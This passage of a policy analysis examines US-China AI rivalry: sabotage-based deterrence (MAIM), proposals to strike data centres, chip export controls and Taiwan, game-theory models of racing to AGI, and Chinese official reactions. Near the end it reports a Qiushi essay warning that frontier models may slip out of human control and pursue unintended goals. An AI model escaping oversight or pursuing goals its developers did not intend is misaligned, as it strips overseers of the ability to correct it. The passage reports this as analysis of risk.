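Much then depends on whether the United States would back down. Delaney thinks it probably would, because American voters care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. Beijing could make backing down easier by slowing its own AI in return. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would be much more likely to escalate. American leaders could save face by saying they had slowed down for safety reasons.

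Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would fear being left powerless. If it does, there is a 60% chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by six months or more, and a 60% chance that the United States would then give way. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as a brake. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not give way. The estimates are rough, and they are not really independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

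### Why MAIM is not like mutual assured destruction

Mazarr argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The superpowers stayed at peace because each could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither had anything to gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, each side stays safe by being ready to attack first, and it has to keep deciding whether it is time to do so.

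In Schelling's terms, mutual assured destruction lowers *h*, the gain from a surprise attack, whereas MAIM requires *h* to stay high, since sabotage deters only if it works. The RAND commentary predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, with "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" as the likely result.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that their first strike is aimed at computers, not cities, and that a mistaken cyberattack on a data centre would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. That is a fair distinction for the milder forms of sabotage. They could also cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that vulnerability can keep the peace, but the treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate, whereas a ban on fortified data centres would protect each side's ability to attack.

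Retaliation in kind would not restore the balance either. If China disabled American AI projects and the United States disabled Chinese ones in return, China would lose less, because it has a ninth of America's compute and a model several months older. It might even prefer that outcome to losing the race. To deter Chinese sabotage, Washington would have to threaten something other than Chinese AI, which would escalate the conflict.

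Mazarr also rejects the view of the future that MAIM depends on. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers anyone total dominance. If he is right, an attack would rarely be worth the risk. But a slow, uneven transition would also weaken one of his own objections to MAIM, because governments would have more time to check the evidence and less reason to stay ready to attack at short notice. MAIM is most dangerous if progress is sudden, which is also when a government would most want a way to stop its rival.

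Mazarr would rather rely on mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt. Under MAIM, making it more resilient would look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

### An American version of the threat

The United States could equally be the saboteur. *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, recommends that the US government use a simulated crisis to work out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese effort to build AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first.

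Stokes was thinking of a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps one that grew out of the country's strength in robotics. He wanted the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China had finished building AGI. At an event in early September he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. He warned that for decades American spies had not organised themselves to collect technological secrets.

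The press made this sound more like a plan. Futurism's headline was *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). A week later TechRadar shortened the message to *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026). The French technology site Developpez.com did quote Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over what they might do in future "the height of recklessness". The military channel of China.com (2026) put much the same phrase in its headline.

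The same list of recommendations includes diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI, and holding an exercise does not amount to a threat. The exercise might even persuade officials that sabotage would not work, because they would have to choose targets and weapons, estimate the risk of a general war, and decide what counts as being close to AGI. CNAS itself warns that the stages of AGI's development may be hard to tell apart if its arrival is neither sudden nor visible. An American president would then face the same problem that Beijing faces under MAIM, the lack of a red line.

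The proposal may still affect how China sees the lead. Chinese planners can now read a former White House official's argument for attacking their data centres, made while the United States is ahead. If they take it seriously, they have a reason to disperse and hide their AI projects, which would make it harder for American intelligence to tell whether any of them was dangerous.

### Explaining the absence of known sabotage

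Nobody has publicly established that China has sabotaged an American AI project. MAIM is meant to deter racing, with sabotage as the penalty, so if it were working, American projects would be holding back for fear of China. Instead, the companies have kept trying to automate their research, and Mazarr reports that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. This weakens the argument a supporter of MAIM could make that the absence of sabotage is a sign of successful deterrence, like the absence of attacks in the Cold War. Fear of sabotage may have slowed someone who prefers to cite safety as the reason, as Delaney's point about saving face implies, but there is no public evidence of it.

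MAIM also seems to lack the condition Hendrycks and colleagues set for it, that states collectively recognise their situation. Mazarr finds that neither government appears to think in these terms. Their 2025 claim that MAIM already described the world was therefore too strong. AI projects were, and still are, vulnerable to sabotage, but deterrence also requires the other side to know about the threat and change its plans because of it.

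The remaining explanations are that the threat was never credible or that nothing has yet happened to trigger it. Both predict that China would have done nothing so far, but what is known of Chinese opinion favours the second. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. People who believe this have no reason to attack, even if an attack would work.

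The two explanations could be tested if an American company fully automated its AI research and Beijing knew it. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, China should then begin to escalate, probably with cyberattacks, and let Washington know why. If months passed and it did neither, the RAND critics' view that the threat was never credible would look much stronger. Covert sabotage would make even this test less clear, because a company might mistake it for bad luck.

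## Chip controls and Taiwan

China could slow American AI by halting chip production in Taiwan, where factories make nearly all the chips that developers in both countries want. A halt would affect several American companies at once, whereas a saboteur would have to stop each one separately. The United States has spent four years restricting China's access to the same chips. A conflict over AI could therefore start over the supply of computing power, even if neither government expected superintelligence.

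### How the controls work

American export law covers chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses such technology to make Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so Washington can require a licence before anyone sells them to China. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration used this power to block sales to China of the best AI chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, called the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries.

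The first rules had gaps. They relied heavily on a limit on how fast chips could exchange data with one another. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that manufacturers could understate that speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could raise later. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. In December 2024 it added 140 organisations in China and three other Asian countries to its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

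The Trump administration has loosened some controls and tightened others. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge each application separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Federal Register text caps sales of each product to China at half the amount shipped for use in the United States. By June 2026 Washington had cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, according to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026).

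But a Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. A foreign subsidiary can buy the chip, or the company can rent time in someone else's data centre over the internet. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that subsidiaries outside China need licences too, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

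A rule on renting compute took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster for a frontier developer.

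The rule counts data centres that share work as one, so a provider can't stay below the limit by splitting a customer's jobs between sites. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

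The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. In its press release, BIS called the hardware "American Super Intelligence Technology". Chinese officials who read that could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to keep superintelligence for itself, even if the phrase was only meant as publicity.

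### What the controls have cost Chinese developers

Within days, the November rule led Moonshot to drop a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Renting chips was already getting harder before the rule. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers and that black-market racks of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million.

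Moonshot reportedly expects that the time between its major releases could double. That would increase its average lag behind the American frontier even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as its models are now. When a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, and this rises to six months with a release every 12 months. The longer wait alone would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, and having less compute for experiments would probably add more.

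Other Chinese companies were complaining well before this. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) quotes the head of Huawei's cloud business as saying in 2024 that nobody would deny China's computing power was limited. It also reports that DeepSeek delayed a model because it lacked compute.

The controls have also pushed Chinese companies to rely less on American chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that developers faced higher costs and more uncertainty, and responded by using chips that met the export rules, building more efficient models and improving their software. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres, a less advanced level. So the controls may preserve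 the American lead for now while making China less vulnerable to being cut off later.

### Taiwan as a shield and as a target

Many people have argued that Taiwan's chip industry protects it as a "silicon shield", because China and the United States would both suffer if a war stopped production. A report commissioned by the American chip industry in 2022 estimated that a blockade of Taiwan could reduce economic output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China (Finviz, citing *The New York Times*).

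China could not avoid the loss by capturing TSMC's factories. TSMC needs Dutch machines, which contain German optics, to print its most advanced chips. It also needs Japanese chemicals and mostly American design software. TSMC and the machines' manufacturer, ASML, can reportedly disable them remotely. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, also concludes that China could not restart production without supplies that the United States and its allies control.

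Pham and Scholten think that this kind of dependence prevents war better than a large volume of ordinary trade. Russia found other buyers for its energy after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but China has no other supplier for the Dutch machines. Export controls could weaken the effect, because according to the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations, trade discourages war only if leaders expect it to continue. A government that has already lost access to the best chips, and expects to lose more, gives up less by fighting.

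A threat to cut off supplies can deter China only while it is still receiving some. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in a Hoover Institution volume that the aim should be to frustrate China's drive for self-sufficiency more than to stop the flow of chips. Pham and Scholten similarly want narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them. Their advice would be hard to follow if the chips that keep China dependent also help it catch up in AI.

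Powers-Riggs and Bresnick go further and argue that the shield could become a target. If Beijing believed it was falling irrevocably behind, it could use a war both to take Taiwan and to deprive American companies of chips. They also see a reason for Beijing to act early if it wanted to cut off the supply, because a halt in Taiwan would do less damage once the United States had gained meaningful independence from the island. They think this is unlikely before 2030. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, but it has had to send them back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished product.

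China also has a reason to wait because its own dependence is falling. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working version of ASML's most advanced machine before 2030. The riskiest period would come if China could make enough good chips for itself while American companies still relied on Taiwan. It could then inflict a large loss of compute on the United States and lose much less itself.

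### What a halt would do to each side's compute

Stopping production would not switch off chips already in data centres. Pham and Scholten put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and the Chinese share at 15%, a ratio of about five to one, whereas Parrack estimated nine to one. According to Vision of Humanity, Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, though that figure dates from before 2024.

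Suppose that each country would normally double its compute over the next year, and that a halt cuts off 92% of the United States' new chips. Doubling would be fast but plausible, since Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that TSMC's capacity for the packaging used in AI chips grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. The result then depends on how much of China's supply comes from Taiwan, which is harder to establish because of smuggling and foreign rentals. The table gives each country's compute after a year, with the world's present total set to 100.

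| Situation | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 148 | 30 | 4.9 |
| Halt, China also loses 92% of its new chips | 80 | 16 | 4.9 |
| Halt, China loses half | 80 | 22.5 | 3.6 |
| Halt, China loses none | 80 | 30 | 2.7 |

If both countries depend equally on Taiwan, a halt in its chip supply does not improve China's relative position. China gains only to the extent that it can already make its own chips. Even if China lost no supply, the United States would still have 2.7 times as much compute as China after a year. On Parrack's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, American research would be about 1.6 times as fast as China's, compared with 2.2 times without the halt.

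If both countries kept adding chips at the rates in the bottom row, China would need six and a half years to catch up. If Chinese compute kept doubling every year, catching up would take a little over two and a half years. Both estimates are optimistic for China, because a war would probably also cut its factories off from Japanese chemicals and foreign spare parts. They also assume that the United States would not build replacement factories.

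A war over Taiwan would therefore be a slow way to erase a lead of a few months. It would do more to prevent a larger lead, since American compute after a year would be 46% lower than without a war. American companies would notice the shortfall quickly. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, blamed the shortage in AI data centres on a lack of chips, not power. The case for attacking thus depends on Beijing believing that more compute would give the United States a decisive advantage within a few years.

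### The oil embargo of 1941

The best-known historical warning about export controls concerns Japan. While Japan was fighting in China, the United States began to restrict exports useful to the Japanese military, and in the summer of 1941 it cut off Japan's oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, published within days of the first chip controls in October 2022, supported the controls but compared them to the restrictions on Japan.

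The comparison with Japan shows that a government can prefer a bad gamble to steady decline, so poor odds alone may not restrain Beijing. ThePrint, an Indian news site, cites the historian Edward Miller's view that sanctions on Japan's banking and on four-fifths of its oil and steel left it feeling that it had no choice but to strike. Japan did so even though Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned Pearl Harbor, had warned that American industry would ensure its eventual defeat.

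In most other respects the analogy is weak. Japan could seize oil fields in the Dutch East Indies and pump the oil, but China could not capture TSMC and expect it to work. Japan's ships and aircraft also used up its oil reserves, but a chip that China already owns will keep working for years. The embargo threatened to halt Japan's armed forces, whereas the chip controls slow the growth of one Chinese industry. China can still buy some American chips and is getting better at making its own.

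Japan was also already at war, and could hope that a quick victory would make the United States settle. China is at peace, and a war with the United States could turn nuclear. Japan attacked little more than four months after losing its oil, while China has been under chip controls for four years. The chip controls may be worse in one way, because Washington has not said what Beijing could do to get them lifted.

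A better precedent may be CoCom, the arrangement through which the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet Union during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that CoCom's list of restrictions kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. CoCom didn't lead to war, but China claims Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and the Soviet Union had no comparable claim.

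### Whether AI has changed Beijing's view of Taiwan

Most analysts who discuss Beijing's interest in Taiwan think it still has far more to do with politics than with chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from September 2026, argues that AI has raised the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted unification long before large language models existed. In May Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

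Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also treat politics as the main motive, and say an AI motive could develop if Chinese leaders changed their minds about AGI. They say it is debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent, and they quote no Chinese leader who links Taiwan to American compute. They note that Xi's order for the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027 matches Silicon Valley's forecasts for AGI. This is probably a coincidence, since American officers were already discussing that date in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

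The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on Chinese companies using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's, which would make little sense if Beijing planned to seize those factories for its own use. But the proposal is much less reassuring about a war to deny chips to the United States, because China would lose less from a halt in production if it no longer bought from TSMC.

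## Whether a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one

Chip controls slow Chinese AI development and so tend to widen the American lead. Specialists disagree about whether a wider lead makes relations with China safer. Some fear that a close race would push both countries to cut corners on safety, while others fear that China would attack rather than let the United States pull far ahead.

### The case for a wide lead

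Anthropic's *2028*, an essay from May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington has tightened the chip controls and made distillation much harder, and the best American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

Anthropic is mainly concerned that the Chinese Communist Party could use the most capable AI for repression and military advantage. It wants democracies to lead for that reason, but it also calls a neck-and-neck race destabilising. It expects companies with a close rival to release models before testing them properly, and governments to avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind. It thinks talks with China about AI safety would go best if the United States had a large advantage, because Washington would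 have more to bargain with.

A narrow lead could encourage haste, because the leader has less time to fix safety problems before a rival catches up. A company 18 months ahead could stop for six months to fix a problem and still be a year ahead of a rival that kept going. If it were only three months ahead, the same pause would leave it three months behind. The argument that a wide lead makes talks easier is weaker. A country that is far behind has more reason to want a deal but less to offer, since the leader gains little when a rival two years behind promises to slow down.

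Anthropic has an interest in its conclusion, because the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. But others have made the same case. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States could use part of a "healthy lead" to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that Washington might not want to, since the Trump administration has made AI dominance its goal and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

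### The case against seeking one

Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and then accept American terms. This is unlikely to go smoothly, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The paper argues that states probably would not normally fight a preventive war over superintelligence, but that a nuclear power might risk one if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

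Katzke and Futerman accept that a rival might hold off attacking if it thought it could win the race, but they think the race would have to be so close that both countries put almost everything into building superintelligence and had no time left for safety. If they are right, a lead narrow enough to keep China from attacking would be too narrow for the United States to slow down safely.

Katzke and Futerman also see a dilemma in keeping American research secret. If Chinese spies can steal it, China will keep up and the United States will gain little from racing, but if they can't, China may turn to force. Anthropic wants to close the peaceful routes by which Chinese companies catch up, including smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation. That would protect the American lead but leave Beijing with fewer alternatives to an attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race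 to very powerful AI in which the trailing countries regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

Anthropic and its critics largely worry about different kinds of instability. Apart from the growth of Chinese power, Anthropic's main worry about a close race is hasty development, which could cause an accident or let criminals misuse a model. The critics worry more about an attack by the losing country. A wider lead could make hasty development less likely but an attack more likely.

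Some disagreement remains, because Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a decisive lead would make development safer. They think that only a very sudden jump in AI ability could give one country military dominance, and that such a jump would leave engineers the least time to learn how to control the AI. This objection has less force against a lead that builds up over several years.

### When racing is the best reply

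*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two identical countries. Each makes one choice, either to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer the expected damage from a riskier AGI.

The report uses only symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20. If both countries make the same choice, they have equal chances of being first, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has only a 20% chance. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by 10. The table gives the American payoff first.

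| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| United States accelerates | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 74 by accelerating (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10) and 60 by holding back. If China accelerates, the United States gets 50 by accelerating and 26 by holding back. The United States does better by accelerating in either case, and so does China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by both holding back.

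In general, let *A* be the value of being first, *B* the value of being second, *c* the damage to each country, and *x* the chance that a country which holds back alone still comes first. Accelerating is always the best reply if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If *c* rises above 24, a country does better by holding back as long as its rival does too. If *c* is 30, for instance, holding back is worth 60 and accelerating alone is worth 54. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate too, because it will suffer the damage either way and would probably come second if it held back.

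The outcome then depends on trust. With *c* at 30, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence has this structure, but they are much more hopeful about it. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, an 11% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify holding back. For the RAND example to have the same threshold, *c* would have to be 216, more than twice the value of winning.

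### What repeated play changes

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates.

This threat can prevent a race even when accelerating would be the best choice in a single round. With *c* back at 10, and ignoring any profits made before AGI arrives, it works if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 42%. A country that cheats gains 24 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it also starts a race that leaves it 10 worse off. If the chance is 10%, the expected gain from cheating is 2.4, which is less than the loss, but at 50% the expected gain is 12 and the agreement collapses. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI seems close.

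If careful development earns more profit along the way than a race would, both countries have another reason to be patient. But they have another reason to cheat if either can take its rival's customers by accelerating alone.

The threat also depends on noticing that the other side has cheated. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two companies that can each hide new models for a fixed time before deploying them. If the companies agree to move at half speed and one can hide its work for six months, it can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The longer the delay, the harder it is to sustain restraint. This is a problem for any understanding between Washington and Beijing, because American companies already keep their strongest models secret.

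### Giving one side a head start

A small change to the RAND example shows how Anthropic and its critics could both be right. The values of 100 and 20 and the damage of 10 stay the same, but one country starts ahead. The probabilities are again only illustrative.

| | Narrow lead | Wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's chance of being first if both hold back | 40% | 5% |
| Follower's chance if it alone accelerates | 70% | 10% |
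| Follower's net gain from accelerating alone | 14 | −6 |
| Follower's gain from an attack that makes the race even | 8 | 36 |

When the lead is narrow, accelerating greatly improves the follower's chances, so it is worth the risk. When the lead is wide, the follower would probably lose anyway and has little reason to make AGI more dangerous. The leader has no need to accelerate either, because doing so would raise its chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points. That gain is worth 4, less than the damage of 10.

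But the follower has much more to gain from an attack when the lead is wide. If it expected to lose 20 from retaliation, it would attack a leader that was far ahead but not a close competitor. If it expected to lose 50, it would not attack in either case. The critics' position is therefore stronger if China can stop American AI with little risk of retaliation, such as through a cyberattack that nobody could trace, and Anthropic's is stronger if it cannot.

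Both dangers shrink if coming second is less disastrous. If coming second were worth 60 instead of 20, the gain from attacking a distant leader would fall from 36 to 18, and the gain from accelerating in a close race would fall from 14 to 2. Anthropic itself says the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. If Beijing believed that, it would have less reason to attack a leader, but American companies would also have less reason to fear a close race.

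The follower may take more risks than the table implies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' choices depended on whether they were ahead or behind, and that unsafe development appealed to them when it offered a chance to recover, even at substantial risk to themselves. They also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are modest evidence about how governments or large companies behave. Still, they raise the possibility that a wider American lead would make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less careful.

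### Deploying a system that both sides think is unsafe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a more pessimistic model. Tan treats AGI as a real option, an investment that its owner can make now or postpone. Uncertainty normally makes waiting more attractive, but Tan finds that it need not if the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt both sides equally.

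Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and a failure would do 200 in damage to each country. If safe AGI is worth 40 to whoever deploys it first, the expected value of deploying is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, or −18. But if the rival deploys first, the country that waited gets none of the benefit and still bears expected damage of 0.2 × 200, or 40. Each government would rather have −18 than −40, so each tries to deploy first, although both expect to be worse off than if neither deployed.

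The expected damage does not affect the decision, because it is the same whoever deploys. In this example, deploying first is better than coming second whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a failure did 400 in damage instead of 200, the upper limit would rise to 112.5 and the lower one would stay at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which governments would knowingly deploy at an expected loss.

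*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), is the forerunner of this work. It models teams that give up safety precautions to finish first. According to Abraham and colleagues, it examines how the risk of disaster depends on the teams' abilities, their hostility to one another and what they know. Tan adds the question of when to deploy.

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If both would wait, waiting is worth 0, which is better than −18. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, whereas the RAND model describes countries that can still choose whether to start one. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since a government can stop a race after joining it, but it fairly describes what many people in the industry believe about their rivals.

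A wide lead would make the assumption false for the leader. Tan agrees that a country which could verify that its rival was far from having AGI could ignore the pressure and put safety first, which supports Anthropic's position. But a follower that saw that the leader was about to reach AGI might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. To prevent this, the lead would have to be wide enough that the follower had nothing very dangerous to deploy. A lead of a year or two might not be enough if the follower's models were already powerful.

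Believing that a rival is careless makes matters worse. Suppose a government thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Letting the rival go first would add 20 to the expected damage, twice the cost of deployment, so the government would deploy first even if AGI brought it no benefit. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, which gives American officials some reason to think this way. The concern may be justified, but it could still lead a government to race to deploy a system it considers unsafe.

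### Whether danger can restrain the leader

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the size of the danger. In their model, the risk of disaster rises as the most capable AI gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. Each company can slow down or speed up at any time. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is not stable, because the leader does better by slowing down at least briefly. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

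Restraint in this model requires the leader to let its rival catch up. The leader slows or stops while the follower keeps going at full speed, and once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety research allows. The leader accepts this because it expects the follower to stop racing. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival never does ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced.

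Unlike in Tan's model, a rival here can respond to restraint and has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. This seems closer to reality while AI is still developing in stages. Tan's model fits the final stage better, if deploying a single system would decide the outcome.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also weakens the assumption that a leader would use its advantage to be careful. In the model, when AI has got too far ahead of safety research, the leader prefers to keep racing because a pause would have to be very long. A company that gained its lead by neglecting safety might therefore never use that lead to improve safety. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. However, the companies in the model cannot attack each other, so it does not cover whether a government would allow its rival to stay ahead.

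### When a narrow lead lasts and when it grows

A narrow lead is likely to be stable if progress is gradual and the follower can catch up. The follower then has little reason to attack, and the leader is not close enough to a decisive advantage to justify reckless development.

If China closes half the gap each year by copying, while the American advantage in computing power adds four months a year, the lead eventually settles at eight months, whether it starts at two months or 24. This is roughly what has happened since 2023, though the four-month figure is illustrative.

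Now suppose that better AI also speeds up research, so that each month of lead adds another 0.6 of a month over the following year. Copying then no longer stops the gap from growing. An eight-month lead grows to about 13 months after one year, 18 after two and 24 after three, and it keeps growing. A two-month lead would reach about 16 months in three years. Recursive self-improvement can make a narrow lead dangerous in both ways, because both sides have reason to rush and the follower can see that it will soon be unable to catch up. In the bargaining model, an expected shift of this kind can make an attack rational while the two countries are still nearly level.

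A wide lead could also develop gradually, without recursive self-improvement, if American policy reduced copying. If China closed only a fifth of the gap each year instead of half, the lead would eventually settle at 20 months, within the range that Anthropic wants. Starting from eight months, it would take two years to pass 12. Beijing would probably resent this, but it would have time to adjust, and it would not lose enough in any single year to make a war worthwhile.

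Anthropic expects the American lead to widen faster because, it argues, an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" as AI does more of the research. It says people will probably look back on 2026 as America's opportunity to break away. If Chinese leaders came to believe this, they would have a reason to act before the lead became wide.

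## How China has responded so far

China has responded to the American lead mainly with statements, talks and support for its own AI industry. Its harshest publicly known response was to restrict exports of rare earths, and AI was only part of the reason.

### What Beijing says about American AI

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could exploit previously unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale. The clearest change in the following weeks was diplomatic, although theories of preventive war predict that a sudden advance like this will alarm a rival. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model", apparently meaning Mythos, and by mid-May Beijing had agreed to hold talks on AI.

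At least one Chinese commentator treated Mythos as a standard to beat. In a September essay, *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had outscored the later Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws, and concluded that the gap at the frontier was still narrowing. Barry's estimate of GLM-5.3's hacking ability was much less favourable.

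Chinese officials were sharper that month about the American debate over slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development, but only to the extent that democracies could keep their lead over China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reported two objections to this kind of slowdown, which would keep China in second place. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages.

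State media did report the warnings about AI itself. A *Global Times* report, translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), covered three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In February, China Daily published an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the phrase "better slow than sorry" in the headline. A Straits Times columnist wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

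The strongest statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control. It said that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. It adds that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

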